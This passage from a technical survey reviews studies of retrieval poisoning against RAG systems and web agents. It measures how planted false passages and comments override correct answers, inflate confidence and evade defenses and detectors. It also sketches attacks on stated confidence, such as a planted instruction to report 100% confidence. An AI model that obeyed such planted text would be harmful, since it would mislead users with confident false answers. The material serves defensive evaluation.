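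Even with a well-chosen threshold, a system may refuse the wrong questions. Zhou and colleagues measure this with two rates. The *proper refusal rate* is the share of questions the model refuses among those it should refuse, and the *over-refusal rate* is the share it refuses among those it should answer. They sort questions into these groups by how often the model answers them correctly over repeated attempts. In their experiments, one method of training models to refuse increased over-refusal and another reduced it, but better refusals did not reliably bring better calibration or higher accuracy. Confident errors could therefore fall after such training because the model refuses more often, rather than because its judgment improves. Measuring the over-refusal rate on clean questions would show how many useful answers were lost.

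## Experiments that record confidence when the retrieved text is false

Several recent experiments recorded both accuracy and confidence when some of the text in the prompt was false. Wrong answers often came with high confidence, though the results depend on what the false text said and how the researchers measured confidence.

### Clean, poisoned and mixed passages

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) used 100 questions with short factual answers from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, first answered them without any retrieved passages. GPT-4o got 74 right and Llama got 49.

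Each model then answered every question with three passages, of which zero to three were false. The clean passages came from a keyword search of Wikipedia for the question and its correct answer. Llama was instructed to write the false ones to contradict the correct answer in a confident, encyclopedic tone. The question prompt included instructions to answer from the passages and, if they conflicted, to choose the most reliable information.

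#### How often passages override a known answer

Let $W$ be the questions that the model answered correctly without passages, and let $E_c$ be those questions in $W$ that it answered incorrectly with mixture $c$. The *Parametric Override Rate* is

$$\mathrm{POR}_c=\frac{|E_c|}{|W|}.$$

Yigit-Sert prints only the rates, but they are precise enough to recover the counts.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
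|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.378 (28 of 74) | 0.417 (20 of 48) |
| 1 | 0.419 (31 of 74) | 0.479 (23 of 48) |
| 2 | 0.459 (34 of 74) | 0.583 (28 of 48) |
| 3 | 0.568 (42 of 74) | 0.563 (27 of 48) |

Llama's rates fit 48 questions, although the text gives 49. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions.

GPT-4o knew the answers to 74 questions but got 42 of them wrong when given false passages, a rate of 0.568. It already got 28 wrong with clean passages, so the false passages added a net 14 errors, a rise of 0.19. For Llama the rise is 0.15.

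The high rate with clean passages has several possible causes. No one checked that the Wikipedia passages contained the answers, and for some questions they probably don't, such as whether a pen or a sword is more useful in a physical fight. An answer counts as incorrect if it fails to express the correct fact, so a model counts as overridden if it replies that the passages don't settle the question. The set $W$ also comes from a single run at a temperature of 0.2, which leaves some randomness in the answers. In a second run without passages, the model would probably answer a few of the 74 incorrectly too, and that number would be a useful baseline.

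The override rate also doesn't show what replaced the correct answer. The instructions for writing false passages didn't specify a target answer, so the three passages for one question may contain different false claims. In one example, GPT-4o or Llama (the study doesn't identify which) answered that the human brain has 86 billion neurons when given no passages and 97 billion when given false ones. An attacker who wanted a specific wrong number might still have failed.

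#### Accuracy as the share of false passages grows

The *Poison Ratio Curve* plots accuracy against the share of false passages. If $R_{i,c}$ is 1 when the answer to question $i$ is correct with mixture $c$, and $p_c$ is the share of passages that are false, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_{i,c},\qquad \mathrm{PRC}=\{(p_c,\mathrm{Acc}_c)\}.$$

This accuracy covers all 100 questions, including those the model couldn't answer on its own. Accuracy fell for both models as the share of false passages grew. A statistical test for matched yes-or-no results (Cochran's Q) gave p-values of 0.004 for GPT-4o and 0.003 for Llama. The test shows that accuracy differs somewhere among the four mixtures, but it doesn't show a particular breaking point. Yigit-Sert describes a sharp break for Llama with two false passages, but this is a difference of five questions in the override rate, which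 then falls by one question with three false passages.

Each step along the curve replaces a true passage with a false one. Accuracy could fall because the model has less correct evidence, more false evidence, or both. A second curve, with irrelevant passages in place of the false ones, would separate these effects. With three passages, the curve also has only four points, so it doesn't show the effect of an attacker who controls one passage in ten.

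#### Confidence Inflation

Yigit-Sert also read each answer and labeled its wording as low confidence (0), medium (1) or high (2). *Confidence Inflation* is the average label of the errors with mixture $c$ minus the average label of the errors with clean passages:

$$\mathrm{CI}_c=\frac{1}{|E_c|}\sum_{i\in E_c}\mathrm{conf}_{i,c}-\frac{1}{|E_{\text{clean}}|}\sum_{i\in E_{\text{clean}}}\mathrm{conf}_{i,\text{clean}}.$$

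With one false passage, it was 1.165 for GPT-4o and 0.873 for Llama. With three, it was 1.607 for GPT-4o and 1.591 for Llama. The study gives no values for two false passages.

A difference of 1.607 is large on a scale that ends at 2. GPT-4o's errors with clean passages had an average label of at most 0.393, so at least 61% of them had the lowest label. These errors were mostly hesitant answers, and many may have been replies that the passages didn't contain the information. The errors with false passages were mostly firm statements.

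The formula compares errors on different questions, so it can report inflation when the model's confidence hasn't changed on any of them. Suppose a model answers ten questions as follows:

| Number of questions | With clean passages | With false passages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | wrong, low confidence (0) | wrong, low confidence (0) |
| 6 | right, high confidence (2) | wrong, high confidence (2) |
| 2 | right, high confidence (2) | right, high confidence (2) |

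Every question keeps its label, but the average label of the errors rises from 0 to $12/8=1.5$ because the false passages make confident answers wrong. This is harmful, but the passages do not make the model more confident. An evaluator could distinguish the two effects by comparing labels on the questions that were wrong both times, and by separately reporting the model's original confidence on the questions it newly got wrong.

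The labels also have weaknesses. One person assigned them, and the study reports no check by a second reader. The instruction to answer in one sentence if possible left little room for a hedge. One poisoned answer is the single word "Trump", which contains no hedge but doesn't show how much probability the model assigned to the name.

Confidence Inflation doesn't account for the number of errors, so the rate of high-confidence errors is more informative. The printed figures allow a rough estimate of that rate. For GPT-4o, at most 20% of the clean errors could have had the highest label, and at least 61% of the poisoned errors must have had it. Multiplying these shares by the override rates gives high-confidence errors on at most 7% of the known questions with clean passages and at least 34% with false ones. The rise is at least 27 points, compared with 19 for the override rate, because some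 less confident errors were replaced by high-confidence ones. The estimate assumes that the labels cover the same errors as the override rates, which is doubtful because whole-number labels on 31 and 28 errors can't produce the printed value of 1.165 for one false passage.

### A false claim on a web page

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on models that choose an action on a web page. It recorded the confidence of each choice before and after an attack, so its comparisons use the same questions. The task is not RAG, since it has no corpus or retriever and the answer is a button instead of free text. It is relevant here because the models return a probability for every button, so nobody has to interpret the wording of an answer to measure confidence.

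The four models were two versions of TypeSafe AI's Jev, OpenAI's Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1. To save time, all four choose an answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Each of the 1,440 tasks was a small calculation, with the numbers and two to four answer buttons shown on a page. The page also included a comment from an outsider, which had one harmless version and two false ones.

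In one task, the page shows A as 2 and B as 3, and the user asks whether A is greater than B. The *false conclusion* states that someone has verified that A is greater than B. The *false evidence* states that A really means −2 and B means −3, so the model can work out the wrong answer itself. The correct numbers stay on the page in every version.

The table gives accuracy, average confidence and expected calibration error (ECE, the gap between confidence and accuracy), all in percent.

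| Model | Harmless comment | False conclusion | False evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8 / 93.0 / 2.2 | 36.8 / 83.4 / 47.2 | 36.6 / 76.0 / 41.1 |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5 / 95.4 / 1.7 | 80.5 / 86.5 / 6.9 | 27.2 / 79.9 / 52.8 |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0 / 76.6 / 3.4 | 33.8 / 79.4 / 45.7 | 45.0 / 54.8 / 11.8 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6 / 90.4 / 3.3 | 43.0 / 89.3 / 46.9 | 40.4 / 79.0 / 38.6 |

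Average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.6% to 36.7% with a false conclusion and to 36.1% with false evidence, mainly because accuracy fell. When the comment stated a false conclusion, Jev 1.13's confidence fell by almost 10 points, but its accuracy fell by 58 points. Good calibration on clean pages, which TypeSafe trains Jev to achieve, therefore did not predict calibration under attack.

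The averages also don't show how uneven the damage was. Jev 1.14 mostly resisted false conclusions and stayed fairly well calibrated, but with false evidence it had the highest ECE in the table. Luna Decisions had the reverse pattern. Testing with only one kind of false text would therefore have given the wrong ranking of these two models for the other kind.

#### Four classes of outcome

Li and colleagues then took the tasks that each model got right with the harmless comment and classified the outcomes under attack. $P(c)$ and $\tilde P(c)$ are the probabilities of the correct action before and after poisoning, and $\tilde C$ is the model's confidence in the action it chose after poisoning. They set the confidence threshold $\tau$ at 0.8.

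| Class | Outcome after poisoning | Jev 1.13, false conclusion | Jev 1.13, false evidence | Luna Decisions, false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | correct, $\tilde P(c)\ge P(c)$ | 1.3% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| S2 | correct, $\tilde P(c)<P(c)$ | 37.3% | 33.9% | 50.0% |
| S3 | wrong, $\tilde C<\tau$ | 15.2% | 20.9% | 39.8% |
| S4 | wrong, $\tilde C\ge\tau$ | 46.2% | 42.6% | 7.6% |

S3 and S4 add up to the share of correct decisions that the attack overturned. Software that blocks any choice below the threshold would catch the S3 errors but miss the S4 errors. False evidence overturned 64% of Jev 1.13's correct decisions and 47% of Luna Decisions', but such a filter would have let through nearly six times as many of Jev's errors as of Luna's. S4 was larger than S3 in six of the eight combinations of model and false comment.

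The distinction between S1 and S2 is less useful. The probability of the correct action fell in 87% to 99% of cases, but this counts a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 the same as one from 0.99 to 0.51. Many of the starting probabilities were high, so they had little room to rise. The average size of the fall would show how close the decisions that stayed correct came to failing.

The boundary between S3 and S4 depends on the chosen threshold, as does any high-confidence error rate. The four classes also leave out tasks that the model got wrong before the attack. Luna Decisions started with 1,137 correct tasks and Jev 1.13 with 1,365, so their percentages are based on different sets of tasks.

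#### Why a stricter threshold did not help

An operator might respond to the S4 errors by raising the threshold. Here is what happened to Jev 1.13's 1,440 decisions in each condition:

| Comment on the page | Passed at 0.80: right | Passed at 0.80: wrong | Passed at 0.95: right | Passed at 0.95: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1,242 | 9 | 1,089 | 2 |
| False conclusion | 228 | 696 | 20 | 464 |
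| False evidence | 114 | 586 | 33 | 317 |

With a false conclusion, the stricter threshold blocked a third of the errors and more than nine-tenths of the correct decisions that had previously passed. The share of passed decisions that were wrong therefore rose from 75% to 96%, but the high-confidence error rate over all tasks fell from 48% to 32% because fewer decisions passed. An evaluator who reported only the high-confidence error rate would conclude that the stricter threshold had helped.

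A confidence threshold works only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, and here wrong answers tended to have higher confidence. The counts imply an AUROC of at most 0.36 for Jev 1.13 with false conclusions, where 0.5 is chance. The S2 cases suggest why. The false comment took some probability away from the correct button even when the model still chose it, but did not reduce the model's confidence when it chose the answer the comment supported.

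The stricter threshold also blocked about 20% of Jev's correct decisions on harmless pages, compared with 9% at the threshold of 0.80.

#### How far the result carries over

This test's figures are a poor estimate for RAG. The false comment was always in the prompt, so the attacker didn't need to get it retrieved. The correct numbers were always there too, whereas in RAG, poisoned passages can push out the evidence. Telling the models to ignore outside comments also reduced the damage, and with this instruction Jev 1.13's ECE was below 4% under both kinds of attack. A RAG system can't be told to ignore the retrieved text, because that text is its evidence.

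Written reasoning also affects accuracy. Li and colleagues compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a general chat model built on the same base, on 48 of the tasks. When the prompt advised caution about the comment, Luna Decisions answered 38.5% of the poisoned versions correctly. The chat model answered 68.8% correctly without reasoning and 95.8% with an average of 28 tokens of reasoning, so part of the gain came from the change of model. Many RAG systems use chat models of this kind, so the figures for the fast models may underestimate the accuracy of those systems. However, retrieved claims are usually harder to check than small sums, and reasoning may help less when the model has no numbers to recalculate.

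### Asking the model how sure it is

Text-generating models usually don't return a probability for the whole answer, so two other studies asked the model to state its confidence.

#### True passages with three kinds of noise

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, first tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia, with no attack. The models answered questions from NQ and three other collections and gave a confidence from 0% to 100%. Their average ECE was above 0.4 with either of two retrievers, so high confidence was a poor guide to correctness for these small models even without added false text.

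To find out why, the team controlled what was in the prompt. In the baseline condition, the model received a single passage that supported the correct answer. In the others, it also received two passages of one of three kinds, all written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Counterfactual* passages support a wrong answer, *relevant* ones are on the question's topic but don't answer it, and *irrelevant* ones are on unrelated topics. The counterfactual passages are the most similar to poisoned ones, although nobody optimized them to be retrieved.

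The table shows the changes from the baseline, averaged over NQ and Bamboogle, a small set of questions that need two facts.

| Passages added to the true one | Fall in AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | Fall in AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two counterfactual | 9.1% | 16.1% | about the same |
| Two relevant | 4.6% | 10.7% | higher |
| Two irrelevant | 8.6% | 15.7% | higher |

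Counterfactual passages also raised ECE by 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for the DeepSeek model, the largest increases of the three. These are probably absolute increases of 0.316 and 0.351, not relative increases of about a third, because Liu and colleagues use percentages elsewhere to mean hundredths of ECE.

The prompt contained two passages supporting one answer and one supporting another, but the models reported about the same confidence in their chosen answer as when there was only one true passage. ECE still rose sharply, so most of the increase must have come from lower accuracy, as with Jev 1.13. A well-calibrated model would have reported less confidence, whichever answer it chose.

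The irrelevant passages serve as a control because they contain no false claim about the question. They still reduced AUROC almost as much as the counterfactual passages did, and they raised average confidence. Some of the AUROC loss seen with false evidence may therefore come from having more text in the prompt. Researchers who compared poisoned passages only with a shorter, clean prompt would attribute the whole loss to the attack.

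Liu and colleagues propose that a model facing contradictory passages should give the answer and confidence it would have had without any passages. They fine-tuned four models on about 2,000 examples that follow this and two similar rules. With a mixture of generated passages, average ECE over the four models and four collections fell from about 0.41 to 0.30. Each model's average still exceeded 0.25, the level above which they consider calibration unsatisfactory. Falling back on parametric knowledge can also replace a right answer with an outdated one if the true passage is newer than the model.

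#### Self-ratings on building regulations

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* measured stated confidence under attack. LightRAG retrieves passages along with entries from a graph of facts that a language model has extracted from the documents. The corpus was a set of British building rules, and the 150 test questions covered details such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The attack planted five *PoisonedRAG*-style passages for each of 75 questions and none for the other 75. The system answered every question three times and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

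| | Clean corpus | Poisoned corpus, all 150 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a usable rating | 427 | 429 |
| Share with the top rating of 5 | 95% | 75% |
| Share of those that were correct | 91.4% | 61.6% |
| ECE | 0.104 | 0.309 |
| AUROC | 0.650 | 0.489 |

Answers with the top rating of 5 were correct 91.4% of the time before poisoning and 61.6% after. The second figure overstates accuracy under attack because it includes questions that were not attacked. Of the 134 answers rated 5 on the 75 attacked questions, only 11.9% were correct. By subtraction, about 97% of the answers rated 5 on the other questions were correct, but a user would see the same rating in both cases.

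Poisoning reduced the ratings somewhat. At most two-thirds of the answers to attacked questions can have had the top rating, compared with 95% of all answers on the clean corpus. But on the attacked questions, correct answers usually had lower ratings than incorrect ones (AUROC 0.188). Jev 1.13 showed the same reversal with false conclusions, although it is a different kind of model with a different task. In LightRAG, too, the planted passages generally appeared alongside the correct evidence instead of replacing it. This conflict may lead a model that follows the correct evidence to rate its answer lower.

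The AUROC and the accuracy of top-rated answers are more reliable here than the ECE. To compute ECE, the study had to convert ratings to probabilities, and it treated a 5 as complete certainty. That choice alone accounts for 0.08 of the ECE of 0.104 on the clean corpus, since 8.6% of the answers rated 5 were wrong. If a 5 had meant 90%, the clean ECE would have been much lower. No answers were rated 1 or 2, so the scale had only three steps in practice, and nearly all the answers were rated 5.

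The study also assessed confidence from the wording of answers, using data from an attack on the graph. Strict accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, while the share of strongly worded answers (those containing "must" or "shall" without a hedge) fell by 4.3 points. In building rules, these words state a legal duty, so a system that copies the style of its documents will use them regardless of its confidence. This result is therefore weaker evidence about confidence than the ratings are.

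A third source of confidence failed for a different reason. As one of its defenses, the system used a smaller model to check whether the cited text supported each sentence of the answer. When no filter removed the planted passages first, this checker's confidence had an AUROC of 0.21. Of the 115 wrong answers that passed the check, 110 cited a planted passage. The planted text did support these answers, so the checker gave them higher confidence than correct answers, which is the same weakness that faithfulness scores have. Among passed answers that cited no planted passage, the AUROC was 0.81.

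All these results come from one commercial model, one corpus and questions written by the person who ran the tests. The self-ratings also came from an extra round of tests after the registered experiments. The gap between 97% and 11.9% is too large to be due to chance, but its size could be quite different with another model, corpus or set of questions.

### When every passage is unhelpful

Zhou and colleagues seem to have found something different. They measured confidence by agreement among 16 answers. Without passages, the model was fairly confident, and rightly so, on the questions it answered most reliably. When the researchers supplied ten passages that did not contain the answer, its confidence varied widely, even on those questions.

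Confidence was scattered in this condition, whereas in LightRAG most answers kept the highest rating. But Zhou and colleagues also describe the models here as strongly overconfident, because accuracy fell even further than confidence. Scattered confidence is therefore not a reliable warning.

One explanation is that false text preserves confidence when it supports a single answer. The unhelpful passages were real search results chosen because they resembled the question, and they didn't promote any particular wrong answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and receives ten such passages about Australian cities. If it answers "Canberra" 6 times in 16, "Sydney" 5 times and "Melbourne" 5 times, agreement is 0.38. If the passages all name Sydney as the capital, it may answer "Sydney" 15 times, and agreement is 0.94.

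The studies differ in too many other ways to test this by comparing them directly:

| Study | Text added | True evidence in the prompt | Source of confidence | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yigit-Sert | three false passages | no | wording | errors much firmer than with clean passages |
| Liu and colleagues | two false passages | yes | stated percentage | average about the same |
| Liu and colleagues | two unhelpful passages | yes | stated percentage | average rises |
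| The LightRAG study | five false passages | usually | self-rating | top ratings fall from 95% to 75% of answers |
| Li and colleagues | one false comment | yes | action probabilities | average falls by up to 22 points or rises by 3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | ten unhelpful passages | no | agreement | widely scattered |

Comparisons within a single study are better evidence, and two of them support the explanation. Yigit-Sert used the same models and labels throughout. The models' errors were mostly hesitant with Wikipedia passages, which may often have lacked the answer, and mostly firm with passages that stated a false one. In Li and colleagues' test, all four models had higher average confidence when the comment stated a false conclusion than when it gave false evidence for one. The difference was 25 points for Luna Decisions and 7 to 10 points for the other three. These averages include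 both right and wrong answers, so they show only that the form of the false claim affects confidence overall, not how much it affects confidence in errors.

Average confidence rose when Liu and colleagues added irrelevant passages, which counts against a simple version of the explanation, in which unhelpful text generally weakens confidence. But their prompts always contained the true passage, so the models had an answer to settle on. Confidence probably depends on whether anything in the prompt supplies a definite answer, true or false. Zhou and colleagues' ten unhelpful passages supplied no such answer, and agreement became much better calibrated when one of the ten was helpful.

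The other likely cause is how confidence was measured, whether as a stated percentage or as agreement. When Zhou and colleagues supplied unhelpful passages, the Brier scores for these two measures moved in opposite directions. A fair test would use one model and one set of questions, supply either false or unhelpful passages, include the true passage in half the cases, and record both measures every time. Each existing study covers only part of this design.

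### Attacks on the confidence itself

The attackers in these experiments wanted to change the answer, and any effect on confidence was a by-product. An attacker who knows that software blocks low-confidence answers has a reason to target the confidence as well. Stated confidence is an easy target because the model generates it as ordinary text, which anything in the prompt can influence. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on how unstable stated confidence is.

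An attack of this kind could raise confidence in a false answer, for example by planting a passage that describes its claim as settled or contains an instruction to report 100% confidence. The experiments may already include a mild form of this. Yigit-Sert asked for false passages that sounded confident and carried no disclaimers, and Li and colleagues' false comments all began with a claim that someone had verified them. Neither test included a hesitant version of the same false claim, so the effect of tone is unknown.

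The attacker could also lower confidence in a true answer. A passage that calls the capital of Australia a matter of dispute might leave the answer "Canberra" unchanged but reduce its stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.5. Software with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would withhold this correct answer. The user would be no better off than after a "blocker" attack, but accuracy measured before the filter would not fall and the attack success rate would stay at zero.

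System B from the earlier comparison of confidence scores shows how much a joint score can change in this way. It answers ten poisoned questions, five correctly with a confidence of 0.8 and five incorrectly with a confidence of 0.3. Suppose an attacker swaps the two confidence levels without changing any of the answers.

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
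| ECE | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.065 | 0.565 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wrong at confidence 0.7 or more | 0% | 50% |

After the swap, system B is worse than a system with no confidence score, because filtering by confidence would withhold every correct answer and show every wrong one.

For a fixed set of answers, the high-confidence error rate cannot exceed the overall error rate, but an attacker with full control of the stated confidence can raise it to that level. The same attacker can also reduce the share of correct answers that pass the filter to zero. A joint score measured only against attacks on the answer is therefore optimistic. An evaluator could test passages written to raise confidence in the target answer and others written to lower confidence in the reference answer, then report the worst result for each threshold.

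Some measures of confidence are harder to manipulate than others. An instruction in a retrieved passage to report 100% confidence doesn't directly affect agreement between repeated answers, although a persuasive false passage can still increase that agreement. Retrieved text can't affect confidence that the system computes from the question alone, before retrieval. But this confidence reflects only how well the model could answer from memory, and operators use RAG largely for questions that the model can't answer that way.

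## Comparing the same questions with and without an attack and a defense

Suppose an attacked system gives the attacker's target answer to 60 of 100 questions, and still gives it to 60 after the operator turns on a defense. The defense may have changed nothing, or it may have stopped the attack on 20 questions and made it succeed on 20 others. The attack success rate is 60% either way. Dahal and Xiong's method, Aligned RAG Evaluation, can distinguish the two cases because it records four answers to each question, one for each combination of clean or poisoned passages with the defense on or off.

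The main tests used 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from NQ. The attack was PoisonedRAG, with one or five poisoned passages per question. The target was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that received the top five passages. Three defenses were adapted to this system.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most elaborate of these defenses. It sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters and removes a cluster whose passages are suspiciously similar. A lone poisoned passage has no near-copies, so this stage leaves it in place by design. The model then generates information about the question without using the retrieved passages, compares it with the remaining passages and discards those that conflict with it. The final prompt includes a warning that the retrieved information may be untrustworthy and an instruction to give the best possible answer.

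KeywordAgg is based on the keyword version of RobustRAG by Xiang and colleagues, which combines answers from separate passages. The third defense, a prompt control, changes only the instructions, asking the model to consider which passages to trust.

### Preventions and introductions

Let $Y_i(a,d)$ be 1 if the answer to question $i$ contains the target answer and 0 otherwise. Here $a$ is 1 for poisoned passages and 0 for clean ones, and $d$ is 1 with the defense and 0 without it. Over $n$ questions, the prevention rate $P$ and the introduction rate $J$ are

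$$P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i(1,0)\,\big[1-Y_i(1,1)\big],\qquad J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-Y_i(1,0)\big]\,Y_i(1,1).$$

A prevention is a target answer that disappears when the defense is on, and an introduction is one that appears. Writing $\bar Y$ for the average over questions, the net reduction is

$$N=P-J=\bar Y(1,0)-\bar Y(1,1).$$

With one poisoned passage on HotpotQA, the undefended system's output contained the target in 60 of 100 cases. TrustRAG prevented 20 of these but introduced the target in 20 others, so $N$ is zero. KeywordAgg prevented 15 and introduced 15, which also left the total at 60. The prompt control prevented 7 and introduced 19, raising the total to 72.

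The exact tie for TrustRAG is partly luck. Dahal and Xiong repeated the test with two other ways of encoding the passages for retrieval. TrustRAG prevented 21 target answers both times, but introduced 10 in one test and 12 in the other. Since a change unrelated to the defense cut the introductions by up to half, the figure of 20 is rough. Every defense still introduced some target answers with each encoding.

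The defended system also doesn't have to answer correctly for a question to count as a prevention. If the undefended system answers "Sydney" and the defended one answers "Melbourne" or "I don't know", $P$ goes up just as it would for the correct answer, "Canberra".

### The change on clean text

The two answers from clean passages give the clean-target change $H$, which is positive if the defense makes target answers more common when nobody has attacked:

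$$H=\bar Y(0,1)-\bar Y(0,0).$$

Adding it to the net reduction gives a contrast, $\Gamma$:

$$\Gamma=N+H=\big[\bar Y(1,0)-\bar Y(0,0)\big]-\big[\bar Y(1,1)-\bar Y(0,1)\big].$$

The first bracket is the number of target answers the attack adds without the defense, and the second is the number it adds with the defense. A positive contrast therefore means that the attack adds fewer target answers when the defense is on, so the defense appears to protect the system.

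The table gives the number of outputs per 100 that contain the target, before and after each defense, with one poisoned passage.

| Collection | Defense | Clean passages | Poisoned passages | $N$ | $H$ | $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | KeywordAgg | 17 → 7 | 60 → 60 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| HotpotQA | Prompt control | 17 → 4 | 60 → 72 | −12 | −13 | −25 |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG | 17 → 29 | 60 → 60 | 0 | +12 | +12 |
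| NQ | KeywordAgg | 2 → 3 | 64 → 42 | +22 | +1 | +23 |
| NQ | Prompt control | 2 → 1 | 64 → 70 | −6 | −1 | −7 |
| NQ | TrustRAG | 2 → 11 | 64 → 46 | +18 | +9 | +27 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG's contrast is 12. Without TrustRAG, the attack raises the count of target strings from 17 to 60, a rise of 43. With TrustRAG, the attack raises it from 29 to 60, a rise of 31. Dahal and Xiong point out that the whole improvement of 12 comes from the higher count on clean text. Under attack, users see as many target strings with TrustRAG as without it.

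By these counts KeywordAgg is better than TrustRAG, since it leaves the same 60 under attack and removes ten on clean text, yet its contrast is 22 points lower. A "defense" that gave the target answer to every question would get an absurd contrast of 43 on HotpotQA, because its count would be 100 in both conditions and the attack would add nothing. Ranking defenses by $\Gamma$ is therefore unreliable without also looking at $N$ and $H$ separately.

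An unattacked system can still produce the attacker's answer because many HotpotQA questions ask which of two things is older or larger, and an answer that compares them will name both. TrustRAG's answers are also long, with a median of 170.5 words on a separate set of clean questions, so they have many more chances to contain the target by accident. This probably explains much of the rise from 17 to 29.

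### What the changed answers actually say

The counts above all come from string matching. For TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, a manual check of the 40 changed cases confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the target string appeared without a real new failure. The net effect on these cases is therefore 10 preventions, compared with zero under string matching.

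Reading only the changed cases misses another 40 outputs that contained the target both with and without TrustRAG. The model may have endorsed the target without the defense and only mentioned it with the defense. To cover these cases, Dahal and Xiong had GPT-4o-mini grade every saved answer without being told which defense or condition had produced it. It counted 35 endorsements without a defense and 11 with TrustRAG, a drop of 24. The check by hand had found a drop of only 10, so most of the other 14 probably come from outputs that still contained the target but no longer endorsed it. TrustRAG's final prompt makes this likely, because a model that assesses a suspicious claim will usually repeat it.

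The judge could also answer "uncertain". In the next table, the lower number in each range includes only clear endorsements, and the higher number also includes the uncertain cases.

| Test | Measure | No defense | KeywordAgg | Prompt control | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one passage | String | 60 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| | Judge | 35–44 | 34–47 | 61–71 | 11–21 |
| HotpotQA, five passages | String | 96 | 91 | 94 | 32 |
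| | Judge | 77–87 | 58–75 | 76–95 | 9–15 |
| NQ, one passage | String | 64 | 42 | 70 | 46 |
| | Judge | 42–53 | 20–33 | 55–68 | 7–18 |
| NQ, five passages | String | 92 | 82 | 92 | 14 |
| | Judge | 59–84 | 47–60 | 65–94 | 2–11 |

With one poisoned passage on NQ, string matching and the judge rank KeywordAgg and TrustRAG in opposite orders. KeywordAgg does slightly better by string matching, with 42 target answers to TrustRAG's 46, but a difference of four in 100 could easily be chance. TrustRAG does much better by the judge's labels, with 7 endorsements to KeywordAgg's 20. It would still have fewer, 18 to 20, if all of its uncertain answers were counted as endorsements and none of KeywordAgg's were.

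The prompt control fails on both measures. With one poisoned passage, it raised clear endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on NQ compared with no defense, and the ranges don't overlap. Accidental string matches therefore can't explain the harm. An operator might add such an instruction because it takes little effort and looks harmless.

Even without a defense, the string-matching count on HotpotQA exceeds the judge's by at least 16 when one passage is poisoned and by at least 9 when all five are. The first gap is much larger than the one Zou and colleagues found between string matching and human readers when nearly every passage was poisoned.

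#### How far the judge can be trusted

Human annotators graded 100 of the outputs without knowing which model, defense or condition had produced them. By design, the sample included many hard cases, such as answers that had changed or that the judge had found uncertain.

| Question for the judge | Outputs that could be graded | Judge uncertain | Agreement where the judge decided | Cohen's kappa |
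|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer endorse the target? | 95 | 26 | 64 of 69 | 0.74 |
| Does the answer abstain? | 99 | 28 | 67 of 71 | 0.72 |
| Is the answer correct? | 98 | 30 | 50 of 68 | 0.40 |

The judge's endorsement verdicts are fairly reliable, but it gave none for more than a quarter of these outputs. On correctness, its verdicts differed from human judgments in 18 of 68 decided cases. That is too often to support any fine comparison, and it matters a great deal for judging whether the defended systems remain useful.

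#### An error in the saved outputs

An early version of the test software saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final response. String matching on those lines found 23 target answers on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage and 26 with five. Dahal and Xiong recovered 290 full responses from the raw logs without rerunning the model, and the counts rose to 60 and 91.

With the truncated text, KeywordAgg would have looked like by far the best defense against one passage on HotpotQA, and one of the two best against five. When the judge scored the full responses, KeywordAgg showed almost no benefit on HotpotQA with one passage (34 endorsements compared with 35). A low attack success rate can come from missing text as easily as from a working defense, and the two can't be distinguished from the rate alone. The results could be corrected here because the raw answers had been kept.

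### Detectors that miss the heavier attack

The same tests covered six detectors that examine the retrieved passages before the model answers and make the system abstain if something looks wrong. These detectors can't introduce a target answer, so $J$ is zero by construction. Dahal and Xiong set each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of 500 clean questions, then kept that threshold for all the attacks.

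Only two of the six detectors, "score gap" and "score dispersion", caught many attacks. Both measure how unevenly the retriever scored the five passages. A PoisonedRAG passage resembles the question so closely that it scores far above ordinary text. With one poisoned passage on HotpotQA, each detector caught 59 of the 60 target answers, but with five, neither caught any of the 96.

When the attacker wrote all five passages, the AUROC of both detectors fell from 0.999 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance, because all five passages scored high and no gap remained between them. Even with the threshold loosened to allow flagging 20% of clean questions, no detector caught more than 4 of the 96.

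A detector based on the lowest of the five scores had an AUROC of zero in this test because it ranked every poisoned set of passages as less suspicious than every clean one. Reversing its rule would have separated them perfectly, but Dahal and Xiong declined to do so because that would have tuned the detector on the attack it was meant to catch. An attacker who planted fewer passages might also defeat the reversed rule, since one ordinary passage in the top five would bring the lowest score back down.

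TrustRAG has the opposite weakness. Its clustering stage needs several similar passages, so it does far better against five malicious passages than against one. The table shows how many answers in 100 still contain the attacker's target answer, as measured by string matching.

| Test | No defense | Score gap detector | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one passage | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| HotpotQA, five passages | 96 | 96 | 32 |
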